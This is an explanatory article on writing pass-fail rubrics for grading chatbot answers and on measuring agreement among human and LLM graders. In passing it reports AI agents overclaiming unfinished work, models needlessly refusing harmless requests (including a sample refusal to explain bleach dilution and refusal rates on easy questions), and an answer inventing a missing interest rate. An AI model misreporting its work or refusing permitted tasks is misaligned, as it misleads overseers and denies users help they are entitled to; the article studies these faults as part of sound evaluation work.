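# Grading chatbot answers pass or fail: how rubrics are written and where graders disagree

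## What a pass-fail rubric is and how agreement between graders is measured

Pass-fail rubric grading is a way to evaluate answers from a chatbot or another AI model. Someone lists separate requirements for what a good answer must contain or avoid, and a grader marks each one as met or not met. Schools and universities have used rubrics for decades. AI developers use them for tasks where no program can check the answer, such as writing a recipe, giving medical advice or planning a trip. A good answer to these tasks can be worded in many ways, so there is no single correct text to compare it with.

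The grader can be a person, but at scale it is usually a language model, often called an LLM judge, in large part because of price. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), three low-priced models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek each graded about 5,000 pairs of an answer and a requirement, at a cost of $0.37 to $4.11 per thousand decisions.

### The parts of the procedure

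A *criterion* is one written requirement. A *rubric* is the full set of criteria for one answer, together with any weights and the rule for combining them. Usage varies. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025), for example, calls each criterion a rubric, so its 1,712 "rubrics" are individual criteria spread over 452 conversations.

Their benchmark tests assistants that people talk to aloud, and one of its conversations shows the remaining parts. The assistant recommends 3,000 to 3,500 calories a day to a user planning a backpacking trip and lists foods to bring. The user first removes breakfast, then asks to drop the jerky, replace the trail mix and energy bars with apples and oranges, and add bread and cheese. These turns are the *conversation history*. The tested model's reply to the last request is the *answer*. The criterion is that the new list must total 3,000 to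 3,500 calories. A grader's yes or no on whether it does is the *verdict*, and the written reason for it is the *rationale*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview enlarged the portions to reach about 3,240 calories and passed. OpenAI's GPT Realtime swapped the foods, but its list totaled 2,500 calories or less, so it failed.

This is an *instance-level* criterion because it applies only to this conversation. A general criterion applies to every answer in a test. For example, in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked their graders the same six questions about every answer, including whether it was safe, whether it was helpful and whether it carried warnings.

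A rubric criterion can ask for a yes or no, a level on an ordered scale, or an unordered category. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) distinguish these three types in *Autorubric*, which describes their rubric-grading software. A scale captures degrees of quality, but graders must decide where a 3 ends and a 4 begins. In *Autorubric*'s one test on chatbot answers, a model grader matched the reference label far less often on scales than on the single yes-or-no criterion. Another common method shows the grader two answers and asks which is better. This avoids having to define "good enough", but the result doesn't show whether either answer meets that standard. The grader also has to pick a winner even when neither answer is better. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare pairs of strong answers and also score each answer separately out of ten. The two answers' scores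 differed by an average of 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, yet both models still picked winners.

Some rubrics allow a third verdict, "cannot assess", for answers that give the grader too little to go on. This option may matter less in practice than it seems to. Rao and Callison-Burch offered it in their comparison of graders, and no grader chose it in any of the 1,225 decisions across the two sets of yes-or-no criteria.

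### One grading call

Gosai and colleagues publish the short prompt they give their model grader. They adapted it from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations.

The grading prompt begins with an instruction to read a conversation and one rubric item, then score how well the last assistant turn follows that item. Software inserts the conversation history and the criterion for each call. The model must reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with two fields. "explanation" holds a sentence or so on why the answer does or does not meet the criterion, and "criteria_met" holds true or false. In the prompt's example, the answer suggests a cheese and mushroom pizza, and the criterion is that recipes avoid dairy. The example output notes that the dish contains a dairy product and sets "criteria_met" to false. The prompt ends with an instruction to return only the JSON.

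This prompt puts the rationale before the verdict. A language model writes from beginning to end, so the reasoning could influence the decision. Each call covers one criterion, so a rubric with four criteria takes four calls. "True" always means that the answer complied, even when complying means leaving something out, as with the dairy.

There is also a small mismatch between the opening, which is about *how well* the answer follows the criterion, and the output, which can only be true or false. The instructions give no cutoff for passing, and much of the disagreement between graders comes from gaps like this. If a hiker's food list came to 2,950 calories, one careful grader might fail it for missing the stated range and another might pass it as close enough, and neither would be breaking the instructions.

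### Measuring agreement

Suppose two graders each read the same 100 answers. Both pass 70 of them and both fail 10. They disagree on the other 20, with each grader passing 10 that the other fails. Their *raw agreement*, the share of answers to which they give the same verdict, is 80%.

Some of that agreement would turn up even if neither grader had read a word. Each of them passes 80 answers in 100. Two graders who handed out passes at random at that rate would both pass an answer 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so they would agree on 68% by luck. *Kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the graders actually cover:

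kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can measure agreement among more than two graders and are interpreted in much the same way.

Two further measures, balanced accuracy and macro F1, compare a grader's verdicts with *reference labels*, which are verdicts treated as correct, usually those of an expert or the majority of several people. A *false pass* is a pass given to an answer labeled fail, and a *false fail* is the reverse. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the grader's accuracy on answers labeled pass and its accuracy on answers labeled fail. *Macro F1* is the average of the F1 scores for passes and for fails. The F1 score for passes combines recall (the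 share of answers labeled pass that the grader passed) with precision (the share of answers the grader passed that are labeled pass). It equals 2 × correct passes / (2 × correct passes + false passes + false fails). The F1 score for fails uses the same formula with correct fails in place of correct passes.

Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the label, can be misleading when most answers pass. If 80 of 100 answers deserve to pass, a grader that passes everything has 80% accuracy, even though it is useless. It is right on all the true passes and none of the true fails, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss. The table compares this grader with the pair from the example, treating one of the two as the reference, and with another invented pair who also agree on 80 answers but pass only half of them.

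| Case (100 answers) | Raw agreement or accuracy | Chance agreement | Kappa | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass 70, both fail 10, split on 20 | 80% | 68% | 0.375 | 69% | 0.69 |
| Grader passes everything, 80 deserve it | 80% | 80% | 0 | 50% | 0.44 |
| Both pass 40, both fail 40, split on 20 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 | 80% | 0.80 |

All three rows would appear in a summary as "80% agreement".

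The same pattern appears in real data. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded reports from three AI research tools against 931 criteria, Rao and Callison-Burch found raw agreement of 78.5% and a kappa of 0.53. That is slightly less raw agreement than the first pair in the table but a clearly higher kappa, because passes and fails were more evenly balanced. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested whether graders kept their verdicts after an answer was translated into other languages. On whether the answer was a refusal, two of the six graders each gave matching verdicts across languages 99.89% of the time, yet their chance-corrected agreement was 0.00. Almost no answer in that group was a refusal, so a grader could match itself nearly always by saying "no". A third grader gave the same verdict every time, so no chance-corrected figure could be reported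 for it. The zero does not show that the graders were bad, because the data contained almost nothing that could distinguish a good grader from a bad one. This is a sound reason to follow the researchers' advice and report both numbers.

Researchers disagree about which measure to prefer. In *Balanced Accuracy*, a position paper written mostly by researchers at Meta, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue for the measure in the title. They give an example of 1,000 answers, 83 of which contain a safety violation. The first grader catches 63 of the violations and raises 133 false alarms, while the second catches 47 and raises 69 false alarms. The second grader scores higher on accuracy, 90% to 85%, and also on macro F1, because harmless answers outnumber violations eleven to one and most of the score comes from avoiding false alarms. The first scores higher on balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%.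 They also simulated 100,000 choices among three graders. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the grader that ranked models best in 75% of them, compared with 71% for macro F1 and 68% for accuracy. Many of the simulated graders were far worse than any in use, because their error rates were drawn evenly from the whole range between 0 and 1. The size of the advantage may therefore not carry over to real graders, but the reasoning about lopsided data does not depend on the simulation.

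Collot and colleagues object to kappa on different grounds. They argue that kappa was built to compare two fallible raters, and that correcting for chance agreement is irrelevant once the truth is known. That seems right when the truth is known. In most rubric grading, though, the "truth" is the judgment of one expert or a small panel, so comparing a grader with it is closer to comparing two fallible raters than they suggest.

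Percent agreement and kappa don't show whether a grader wrongly passes answers more often than it wrongly fails them. Rao and Callison-Burch compared graders with the majority verdict of physicians on 406 HealthBench verdicts. Gemini 3.8 Flash and one version of Perplexity's Decider, a model that returns only probabilities, both matched the majority 79.6% of the time, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. But Gemini made 42 false passes and 41 false fails, while the Decider made 63 false passes and 20 false fails. Someone who used the Decider to screen medical advice would let through a third of the answers that physicians had failed.

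Agreement measures are not interchangeable, so readers also need to check which one a paper is reporting. *Audio MultiChallenge*, by Gosai and colleagues, reports three high figures for its model grader, OpenAI's o4 Mini: a 93% agreement rate with humans in the introduction, and a macro F1 of 0.937 and a kappa of 0.873 over 1,712 verdicts in the results.

### Consistency, agreement and correctness

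A grader is *consistent* if it gives the same verdict when it grades the same answer again. Graders *agree* if they give the same verdict on the same answer. In practice, calling a verdict *correct* nearly always means that it matches a reference label. People often treat evidence of one of these as evidence of another.

Consistency is the easiest to test, because it needs no second grader and no labels. Results depend heavily on the task. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that misreport unfinished work, Claude Opus 4.8 graded 774 cases eight times each. All eight verdicts matched in 91.1% of cases, and a single verdict agreed with the majority 97.7% of the time. Graders seem less consistent when choosing between two answers. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each, with the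 setting that controls randomness at zero, and gave the same verdict all ten times for only 80% of the pairs. In Yagubyan's experiment, 13.6% of repeated verdicts went against the grader's own majority. That experiment tested older, smaller models on pairs deliberately chosen to be nearly equal in quality, so some of the inconsistency probably reflects how little the answers differed.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues extend consistency to include giving the same verdict when an answer's form changes but its meaning doesn't. Their Gemini 2.5 Flash grader marked the Hindi translation of one answer unsafe because it lacked warnings, but marked the English original safe even though it lacked them too.

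Inconsistency is always a defect in a pass-fail grader, because two opposite verdicts on the same criterion cannot both be right. But a consistent grader can still be wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch sent a sample of 106 items to the Decider twice, minutes apart, and it repeated every verdict. On HealthBench, 20% to 28% of its verdicts were still wrong, depending on how they phrased the question. Running such a grader ten times and taking the majority verdict would not correct these mistakes, because each run would repeat them.

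Disagreement between two graders limits how accurate they can be on average. When they give different pass-fail verdicts on an answer, exactly one of them is wrong. In the invented example, they disagreed on 20 of 100 answers, so they made at least 20 errors between them, and their average accuracy can't be above 90%. Their agreement on the other 80 answers doesn't guarantee any useful minimum accuracy, because both could have been wrong on many of them.

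That can happen when graders share a blind spot. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, three model graders agreed with one another far more than the three human annotators did, but their scores did not track the human scores. On all seven of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets with scaled criteria, the model graders agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Both results concern scales, where a shared habit of scoring low can produce this effect, so they are only a warning for pass-fail verdicts. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) sensibly use agreement between model graders to narrow the list of candidate graders for their dental hygiene tutor, and leave accuracy to human experts, who have not yet assessed it.

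Even a grader that agrees with human labels may be responding only to surface features. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, built simple predictors that saw only the surface form of answers. These matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot answers. If a model grader scored about the same there, it might have understood the answers or relied on the same surface features. They propose testing graders by editing an answer slightly and checking that the verdict flips if the edit changes the relevant quality and stays the same if it doesn't.

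Because people assign the labels, a model grader's agreement with them is naturally judged against how often people agree with each other. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents review software designs, reports both kinds of agreement. Two human reviewers working separately agreed on 89.6% of 852 verdicts (kappa 0.75). A single model verdict agreed with a human one 89.9% of the time (kappa 0.74). On the 763 verdicts where the two humans agreed, the majority of nine model verdicts matched them 95.8% of the time. On the other 89, one of the two humans must have been wrong, but the verdicts alone aren't enough to tell which.

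## How criteria are written

Some disagreements between graders come from how a criterion is worded. Recent advice on wording is fairly uniform. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), whose *Rubricon* software uses a language model to write rubrics, say each criterion should state what counts as a pass, test one requirement, contain everything the grader needs, and make sense without the other criteria. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set similar rules for the people who wrote the criteria in *RubricBench*, a benchmark of answer pairs that are hard to tell apart.

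### Drafting choices

A criterion should test one thing. "The answer recommends a hotel near the station and gives its price" tests two, so if an answer names a hotel without a price, each grader has to decide whether that is enough to pass. Writing one criterion for the hotel and another for the price avoids this.

Writers also bundle requirements less visibly, by adding an adverb or a second adjective. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined MoReBench, a benchmark of moral dilemmas with criteria written by professional philosophers. For a dilemma about a student who wants to bring a German shepherd to college, the philosopher's criterion required that the answer "honestly assesses" whether a small dormitory room is "suitable and humane" for the dog. A model's criterion required only that the answer consider the dog's welfare and how well campus life would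 suit it. The same answer failed the first and passed the second. Over 5,181 such pairs, answers met the philosophers' criterion 81.4% of the time and the model's 89.4% of the time, and Zhu and Lazar attribute part of the difference to extra conditions like these. A stricter criterion isn't necessarily worse, and the philosopher may have cared about honesty in particular. But honesty then needs its own criterion, because a fail on the bundled version doesn't show which part was missing.

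A criterion that uses words such as "appropriate", "clear" or "thorough" depends on the grader's opinion. If a user wants blockchain explained to their grandparents, "The explanation is accessible" is weak because graders will make different assumptions about what the grandparents know. "The explanation defines every technical term it uses" is better because a grader can check it against the text. Short examples inside a criterion may also help a little. In *ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark for AI-written research reports, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that examples raised a model grader's macro F1 against human verdicts by 0.01 to 0.04, while having a model expand the wording lowered it by about 0.2.

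A criterion can also describe a mistake and take points away. Sharma and colleagues give each criterion a weight between −5 and 5, add up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets, and divide by the total of the positive weights. Because an answer loses points when it meets a criterion with a negative weight, that criterion has to describe the mistake. "Avoids making a diagnosis without an examination", with a weight of −2, would take points from careful answers. It should say "Makes a diagnosis without an examination".

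Models can mistakenly attach penalties to criteria that describe good conduct. In *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026), a small model, Qwen3-14B, wrote criteria for a HealthBench question from someone in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. All five of its penalising criteria describe good conduct. The rewards and the penalties each total 17 points, so an answer that did everything right would score zero if the grader took the wording literally. Such errors may help explain why physicians' answers to 300 HealthBench questions averaged −0.035 under the model's rubrics but 0.366 under rubrics written by physicians.

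Penalties can also count one fault twice. The physicians' rubric for the labour question gives 10 points for telling the user that staff will arrange an urgent transfer if complications arise, and subtracts 10 for failing to advise the user to call for help and prepare for transfer. An answer that omits transfer can therefore score 20 points lower than one that mentions it. The physicians may have intended a gap that large, but it isn't apparent from either weight alone.

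General criteria are easy to reuse, but they often miss what matters in a particular case. "The answer is complete" could apply to any health question. For the labour question, an instance-level replacement would be "The answer names heavy bleeding as a warning sign". Dhole and Agichtein tested several levels of detail by having model graders score one good and one bad answer to each HealthBench question. The graders told the two answers apart best with criteria specific to the question, and often passed both when the criteria were general. The test favoured specific criteria, though, because a model had produced the bad answers by following criteria from unrelated questions.

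Writing specific criteria takes a lot of work. HealthBench has more than 48,000 of them and drew on 262 physicians, while *ResearchRubrics* took over 2,800 hours for 2,593 criteria and their prompts. To reduce this work, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) condensed HealthBench's criteria for tasks involving health data into 29 general ones in *Health-SCORE*. They used software to group criteria with similar meanings, then corrected the groups by hand. For example, one group included a criterion against inventing patient details and another against inventing laboratory results. For each new prompt, a model rates how relevant each of the 29 criteria is and drops those with low ratings. Yang and colleagues tested the merged criteria mainly as a way to train and prompt models, so it is unclear whether graders apply them more or less consistently than the originals.

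The writer also has to decide how to grade an answer that meets only part of a criterion. "The answer compares the two hotels on price, location and breakfast" leaves it unclear whether an answer that skips breakfast should pass. Adding "Fail if any of the three is missing" makes it clear that it shouldn't. Another solution is a middle verdict. Sharma and colleagues let graders choose "partially satisfied", worth half the points. When they recalculated the scores with partial counted as a fail, the best research tool's score fell from 67.7% to 61.5%, and the other two tools' scores fell slightly more.

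Agreement between model and human graders rose at the same time, from a macro F1 of 0.53–0.57 to 0.72–0.76. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the scores more informative. The rise is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because two categories are easier to match than three. If verdicts were evenly spread, random guessing would score about 0.33 with three categories and 0.50 with two, nearly the same increase. Merging two categories also removes every disagreement between graders about which of the two applies.

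Finally, a criterion should state the facts that a grader needs. Tkachenko and colleagues give their model grader only the answer and one criterion, without the user's question. That grader could apply "The answer tells the user that the museum is closed on Monday, the day they plan to visit", but not "The answer corrects the user's mistake about the dates". Stating the facts also helps graders who see the whole conversation, because they don't have to find the mistake themselves. The backpacking criterion described earlier states only some of the facts. It gives the range of 3,000 to 3,500 calories, but the grader still has to work out how many calories are in the bread and cheese.

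### One criterion, rewritten

Suppose a user asks for an itinerary for one day in Lisbon with their parents, who are in their eighties, and says that their father has to sit down after about ten minutes of walking. The table starts with a criterion that many people would write first, and each revision fixes one problem.

| Criterion | What two graders could still dispute |
|---|---|
| The itinerary is appropriate for elderly travellers. | What "appropriate" covers: hills, meal times, the number of stops |
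| The itinerary includes rest breaks and avoids long walks. | Whether an answer that does only one of these passes |
| The itinerary avoids long walks. (Rest breaks get their own criterion.) | How long a "long" walk is |
| No walk between stops takes more than ten minutes. | What to do when the itinerary gives no walking times |
| The itinerary states a time of ten minutes or less for every walk between stops. | Whether one missing time is enough to fail, and whether walking around a museum counts |

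The final version needs several sentences: "The user's father has to sit down after about ten minutes of walking. Pass if the itinerary states a time of ten minutes or less for every walk between stops, or has no such walks. Fail if any of these walks is longer or has no stated time. Ignore walking inside a stop, such as a museum."

Two strangers should now reach the same verdict on nearly any itinerary, but the criterion has become narrower. It fails an itinerary that says the café is next door to the cathedral, because that walk has no stated time, yet passes one that claims eight minutes for a steep climb that takes twenty. The writer could add an exception for the café and a second criterion for whether the times are true, which graders would need a map to check. Each change makes graders more likely to agree, but it can also move the criterion away from the original question of whether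 the day would suit the user's parents. Clearer wording doesn't guarantee better verdicts, either. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarified rubrics increased model graders' agreement with one another but not with people.

### Yes-or-no questions against rating scales

*A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes how a team at Google tested this kind of rewriting on answers about metabolic health, which includes diabetes, heart disease and obesity. The answers drew on users' health data. The team began with rubrics that used open-ended questions and Likert scales, on which a grader picks one of several ordered ratings. Over several rounds, they broke these into narrower yes-or-no questions, which they call Precise Boolean rubrics. Experts, non-experts and a model graded the answers.

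The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is close to 1 when scores differ mostly because the answers differ, and close to 0 when they differ mostly because of the graders or chance. Agreement was significantly higher with the yes-or-no questions than with the Likert scales.

The new rubrics contained too many criteria for people to work through, and many were irrelevant to the answer being graded, so the team filtered them. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the user's question, the answer and one criterion, and had it classify the criterion as relevant or not. Its classifications matched the majority vote of three medical experts 77% of the time. The filtered rubrics kept the gain in agreement and took people about half as long to complete as the Likert version.

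The saving in time is the most useful result, since the obvious objection to long lists of narrow questions is that they take too long to grade. The gain in agreement is harder to interpret, because a total over many questions is usually more consistent between graders than a total over a few, even if graders are no more reliable on each question. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the number of questions rather than their form. The correlation also describes scores, so it doesn't show how often two graders gave the same verdict on a single question.

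Graders can also agree when the filter is poor. If Gemini wrongly removes a question about a dangerous drug interaction, every grader misses that danger and they still agree. The team concluded that an imperfect filter is good enough, but it could not have detected this kind of error from its agreement figures alone.

A further experiment tested whether scores drop when answers get worse. A model answered health questions twice for each of 141 people with conditions such as diabetes or high cholesterol. It had the person's full data the first time, but for the second, the team removed key measurements and told the model not to use personal health data. The yes-or-no scores dropped consistently, while the Likert scores changed less and inconsistently. This is good evidence that narrow questions catch missing personal detail, but weaker evidence that they catch other faults, such as misreading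 a blood test that the answer mentions.

### Criteria written by experts and by models

Because expert time is expensive, many teams have a model write the criteria. To measure how this affects human graders, Zhang and colleagues had two annotators choose the better answer in 100 pairs from *RubricBench*, once with human-written criteria and once with criteria written by Gemini. Their choices matched the benchmark's labels 92% of the time with the human-written criteria and 61% with Gemini's, where guessing would give 50%. When Gemini did the grading, the match rate fell by about as much, from 83% to 54%.

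In one case, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written criteria require the answer to notice that information is missing and ask for it, while the model-written criteria require correct arithmetic. Under the model-written criteria, an answer that makes up a rate of 3% and calculates correctly therefore scores higher than one that asks for the rate, and more careful grading would not change that.

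The gap would probably be a different size in ordinary grading. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that were likely to mislead a grader, for instance because the worse answer was longer or better formatted, or because model graders had reasoned badly about the pair. The annotators also chose between two answers rather than deciding whether one answer met a standard.

Other comparisons also found that model-written criteria were related to what experts want but far from a replacement for the experts' own. On the labour question, the physicians' criteria covered what to do while waiting for transport, including how to position the mother if the umbilical cord comes out first. Qwen3-14B's criteria mostly repeated that the situation was urgent. Dhole and Agichtein then showed the model the physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions before it wrote its own. Across the 300 questions, this raised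 the rank correlation between scores under its rubrics and scores under the physicians' from 0.43 to 0.55, although the model also wrote more overlapping criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues used a much stronger model, GPT-5.1, and revised its criteria in several steps. They ranked eight answers to each task using their rubrics and again using the experts', and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.43 across four benchmarks. They recommend that experts review the criteria before anyone uses them.

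Experts don't agree on an ideal rubric. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators who independently wrote rubrics for the same questions produced, on average, 10.7 criteria, with a difference of 3.6 between any two annotators. On one case, the annotators' scores ranged from 0% to 100%. Yet the same annotators found the model-written rubric acceptable. It is much easier for a rubric to get an expert's approval than to match what the expert would have written, because a reader may not notice missing criteria.

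Zhu and Lazar's study of MoReBench seems to show the opposite. The benchmark's instructions say that criteria should reflect what most good answers would include, not just one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had three models check whether criteria for 100 dilemmas followed this rule. On average, 59.6% of the philosophers' criteria passed, compared with 80.8% of those from 14 models. The philosophers had the lowest pass rate with all three checkers. One of their criteria, for example, required the answer to explain that refusing medication would leave the user's therapist without a clear way forward. A good answer could easily discuss the refusal without making that point.

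This complaint is reasonable for many of the philosophers' criteria. Zhu and Lazar had models rewrite the 44% of criteria that GPT-5.4 flagged across all 500 dilemmas. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3 for the same answers. At least part of the apparent weakness in the models' moral reasoning therefore came from criteria that demanded particular arguments.

The test can't show that the models wrote better criteria overall. No person judged whether the criteria were general enough, and each of the three checkers had also written some of the criteria under test. They didn't consistently rank their own highest, but they could still all be biased toward the way models write. More general criteria can also be worse at separating good answers from bad ones. In a check on five models, answers met 52% to 59% of the original criteria and 94% to 97% of the rewritten ones. After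 the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, just behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.2. Zhu and Lazar take such results as a sign that small models reason well about these dilemmas, but it is at least as plausible that the new criteria are too easy.

One of the rewrites also breaks the drafting rules above. The original criterion was that calming techniques would help more if the user was having a panic attack and had not taken contaminated drugs. The new one is that the answer recognises uncertainty about the cause and "appropriately weighs" calming techniques against the possibility of an emergency. It is more general, but it combines two requirements and uses a quality word, "appropriately".

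The results from *RubricBench* and MoReBench are compatible because they concern different faults. A model can overlook what decides whether an answer is good, while an expert can insist on a point that a good answer doesn't need. It would make sense for experts to decide what matters and for a model to flag criteria that look too narrow, with the experts making the final decision.

### Criteria drift

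Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people often don't know what they want before they see any answers, though most of this advice assumes they do. Their paper, *Who Validates the Validators?*, introduced the term *criteria drift* for the way people change their criteria while grading. The researchers observed nine people setting up automatic checks, all of whom build products with language models. In the standard task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to list up to three well-known entities mentioned in a tweet, such as people or companies, leaving out hashtags. Participants chose criteria, usually starting from a model's suggestions, and gave the outputs a thumbs up or down.

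Participants changed their criteria in two ways. They added new ones when they came across a kind of failure they hadn't expected, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two people began by failing any output that contained an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which *most* of the entities were proper nouns. Another participant had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable if the tweet contained only "#Nike", and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Participants also interpreted the same rule differently. One took the ban on hashtags to exclude Nike altogether, while another wanted to keep the name and drop the symbol.

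The study was small, and each participant had at most 40 minutes. Participants also graded each output as a whole, which some found difficult because they had to keep every criterion in mind at once. Their criteria might stop changing if they had more time or judged each criterion separately. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would be enough, because participants were reacting to the particular outputs they saw, and new outputs can always raise new questions. They point out that teachers also revise their rubrics as they mark.

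Drift can improve a criterion or weaken it. Noticing the hashtag problem made a vague rule more precise. Changing "all" to "most" may have done the same, but it may also have lowered the standard to match what the model could do. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by having people write criteria without seeing the answers, but those writers then can't learn from failures they didn't foresee.

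Tkachenko and colleagues, by contrast, use sample answers to revise their criteria. They remove a criterion if a weak model's answers pass it clearly more often than a strong model's. They also have a model write deliberately bad answers, look for faults that the rubric doesn't cover, and turn these into new criteria. One round of revision raised the correlation with the experts' rankings from 0.36 to 0.41, and the bad answers produced the largest single gain. The final comparison used answers from other models, so the improvement didn't come only from fitting the samples. Because a model did the revising, the result is limited evidence of how people's standards shift, but it suggests that looking at answers first can lead to better criteria.

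A practical way to combine the two approaches is to revise the criteria on a sample of answers, settle the wording, and only then grade the answers that count. Anyone who plans to use the sample's grades as reference labels should regrade the sample under the final wording. Otherwise some labels will follow a criterion's old meaning, and a model grader that applies the final wording correctly will seem to make mistakes.

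## The reasons graders give for failing an answer

When an answer fails a criterion, the rationale should explain why. Most explanations fall into eight groups. The table illustrates them with invented answers about cleaning mould off bathroom tiles with bleach. Each row comes from a separate conversation, with its own request and criterion.

| Reason for failing | Criterion | Answer | Rationale |
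|---|---|---|---|
| Required content missing: the answer leaves out something it needed | Tells the user to air the room | Explains how to dilute the bleach, scrub and rinse | "The steps cover diluting, scrubbing and rinsing, but none mentions fresh air." |
| Factual or calculation error: something in the answer is false | Gives the right amount of bleach for a mix of one part bleach to ten parts water | "Add 20 ml of bleach to 2 litres of water." | "One part to ten is 200 ml for 2 litres of water, not 20 ml." |
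| Explicit constraint broken: the answer ignores a stated limit on length, format, order or content | Has no more than five steps | Lists seven numbered steps | "The list has seven steps, two over the limit." |
| Request misread or only partly done: the answer does a different task or stops partway | Explains how to remove existing mould | "Run the fan after every shower and wipe the tiles dry." | "Both tips prevent new mould. Neither removes the mould already there." |
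| Conflict with something said earlier: the answer contradicts a previous turn | Suggests a way to air a room that has no window | "Open the bathroom window." | "The user's first message says that the bathroom has no window." |
| Wrong tone or role: the answer doesn't suit its reader or the part the assistant has to play | The notice is polite to the tenants | "Clean your filthy bathrooms." | "The notice calls the tenants' bathrooms filthy, which is insulting." |
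| Harmful content: following the answer could hurt someone | Does not advise mixing bleach with another cleaner | "Add vinegar to the bleach for extra strength." | "The answer recommends adding vinegar, which makes bleach release chlorine gas." |
| Needless refusal: the answer declines a safe request | Explains how to dilute the bleach | "I can't advise on hazardous chemicals." | "The answer gives no instructions, although diluting household bleach is ordinary cleaning." |

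The groups overlap. The answer about vinegar is both dangerous and wrong about the chemistry, and the answer about the window also leaves out any workable way to air the room. Leaving something out can itself be harmful. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) drew 45 error patterns from evaluators' notes on imperfect answers, including failure to warn that making changes may trigger escalation. Anyone who counts reasons therefore needs a rule for answers that fit two groups.

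Each group also contains different faults. Rao and Callison-Burch divide the unhelpful answers in their chatbot test set into five kinds. Some ask for information the user has already given, and some answer a related but different question. Others hedge so much that they give no advice, restate the question, or give long, encyclopedic text. Several of these would count as a misread request in the table, but a developer would need a different fix for each.

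### Published counts

In *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026), four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, each answered 31 questions about the Saudi dialect of Arabic. Human scorers found 466 errors in the 124 answers, nearly four per answer, and gave each error one of nine labels.

| Error label | Errors | Share of 466 | Nearest reason in the first table |
|---|---|---|---|
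| Ambiguous framing | 174 | 37.3% | Wrong tone or role, in part |
| Omission | 84 | 18.0% | Required content missing |
| Irrelevant addition | 63 | 13.5% | None |
| Hallucination | 52 | 11.2% | Factual error |
| Formatting | 47 | 10.1% | Explicit constraint broken, in part |
| Language mixing | 21 | 4.5% | Wrong tone or role |
| Cultural misattribution | 16 | 3.4% | Factual error |
| Instruction violation | 8 | 1.7% | Constraint broken, or request misread |
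| Rendering failure | 1 | 0.2% | None |

These are shares of errors, so they don't mean that 18% of answers left something out. Two of the eight reasons, harmful content and needless refusal, are absent because the scorers had no label for them. An answer could not conflict with an earlier turn, because every question started a new conversation.

Framing's large share is partly due to the subject. One question uses an expression that translates literally as "blue the grocery" and means "dash to the shop". An answer can get the meaning of such an expression right but lose its force or register, which most tests would not check. Framing is also the label that depends most on the scorer's judgment, and Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues have not yet measured how often two scorers would both choose it. Their own usage is inconsistent, since their definitions put drifting into formal standard Arabic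 under language mixing, but their discussion gives a reply in standard Arabic as an example of bad framing.

Other tasks produce a very different mix. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. Of 58,752 attempts, 5,823 failed. Wrong answers made up 95% of the failures, refusals 3%, and answers that hit the length limit 2%. A model that labelled the causes attributed 73% of the wrong answers to misreading an image, though 58% of the questions included one. *KLEAR* (2026) classified 5,808 incorrect answers from three benchmarks and attributed 3,422 (59%) to missing or mistaken knowledge. Only 262 were missing or invalid.

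The share of failures that are refusals also varies widely between models. All the refusals in *Humanity's First Exam* came from Anthropic's models. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because the questions are harmless. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its attempts and failed in 8.8%, so refusals were about 18% of its failures, compared with 3% overall.

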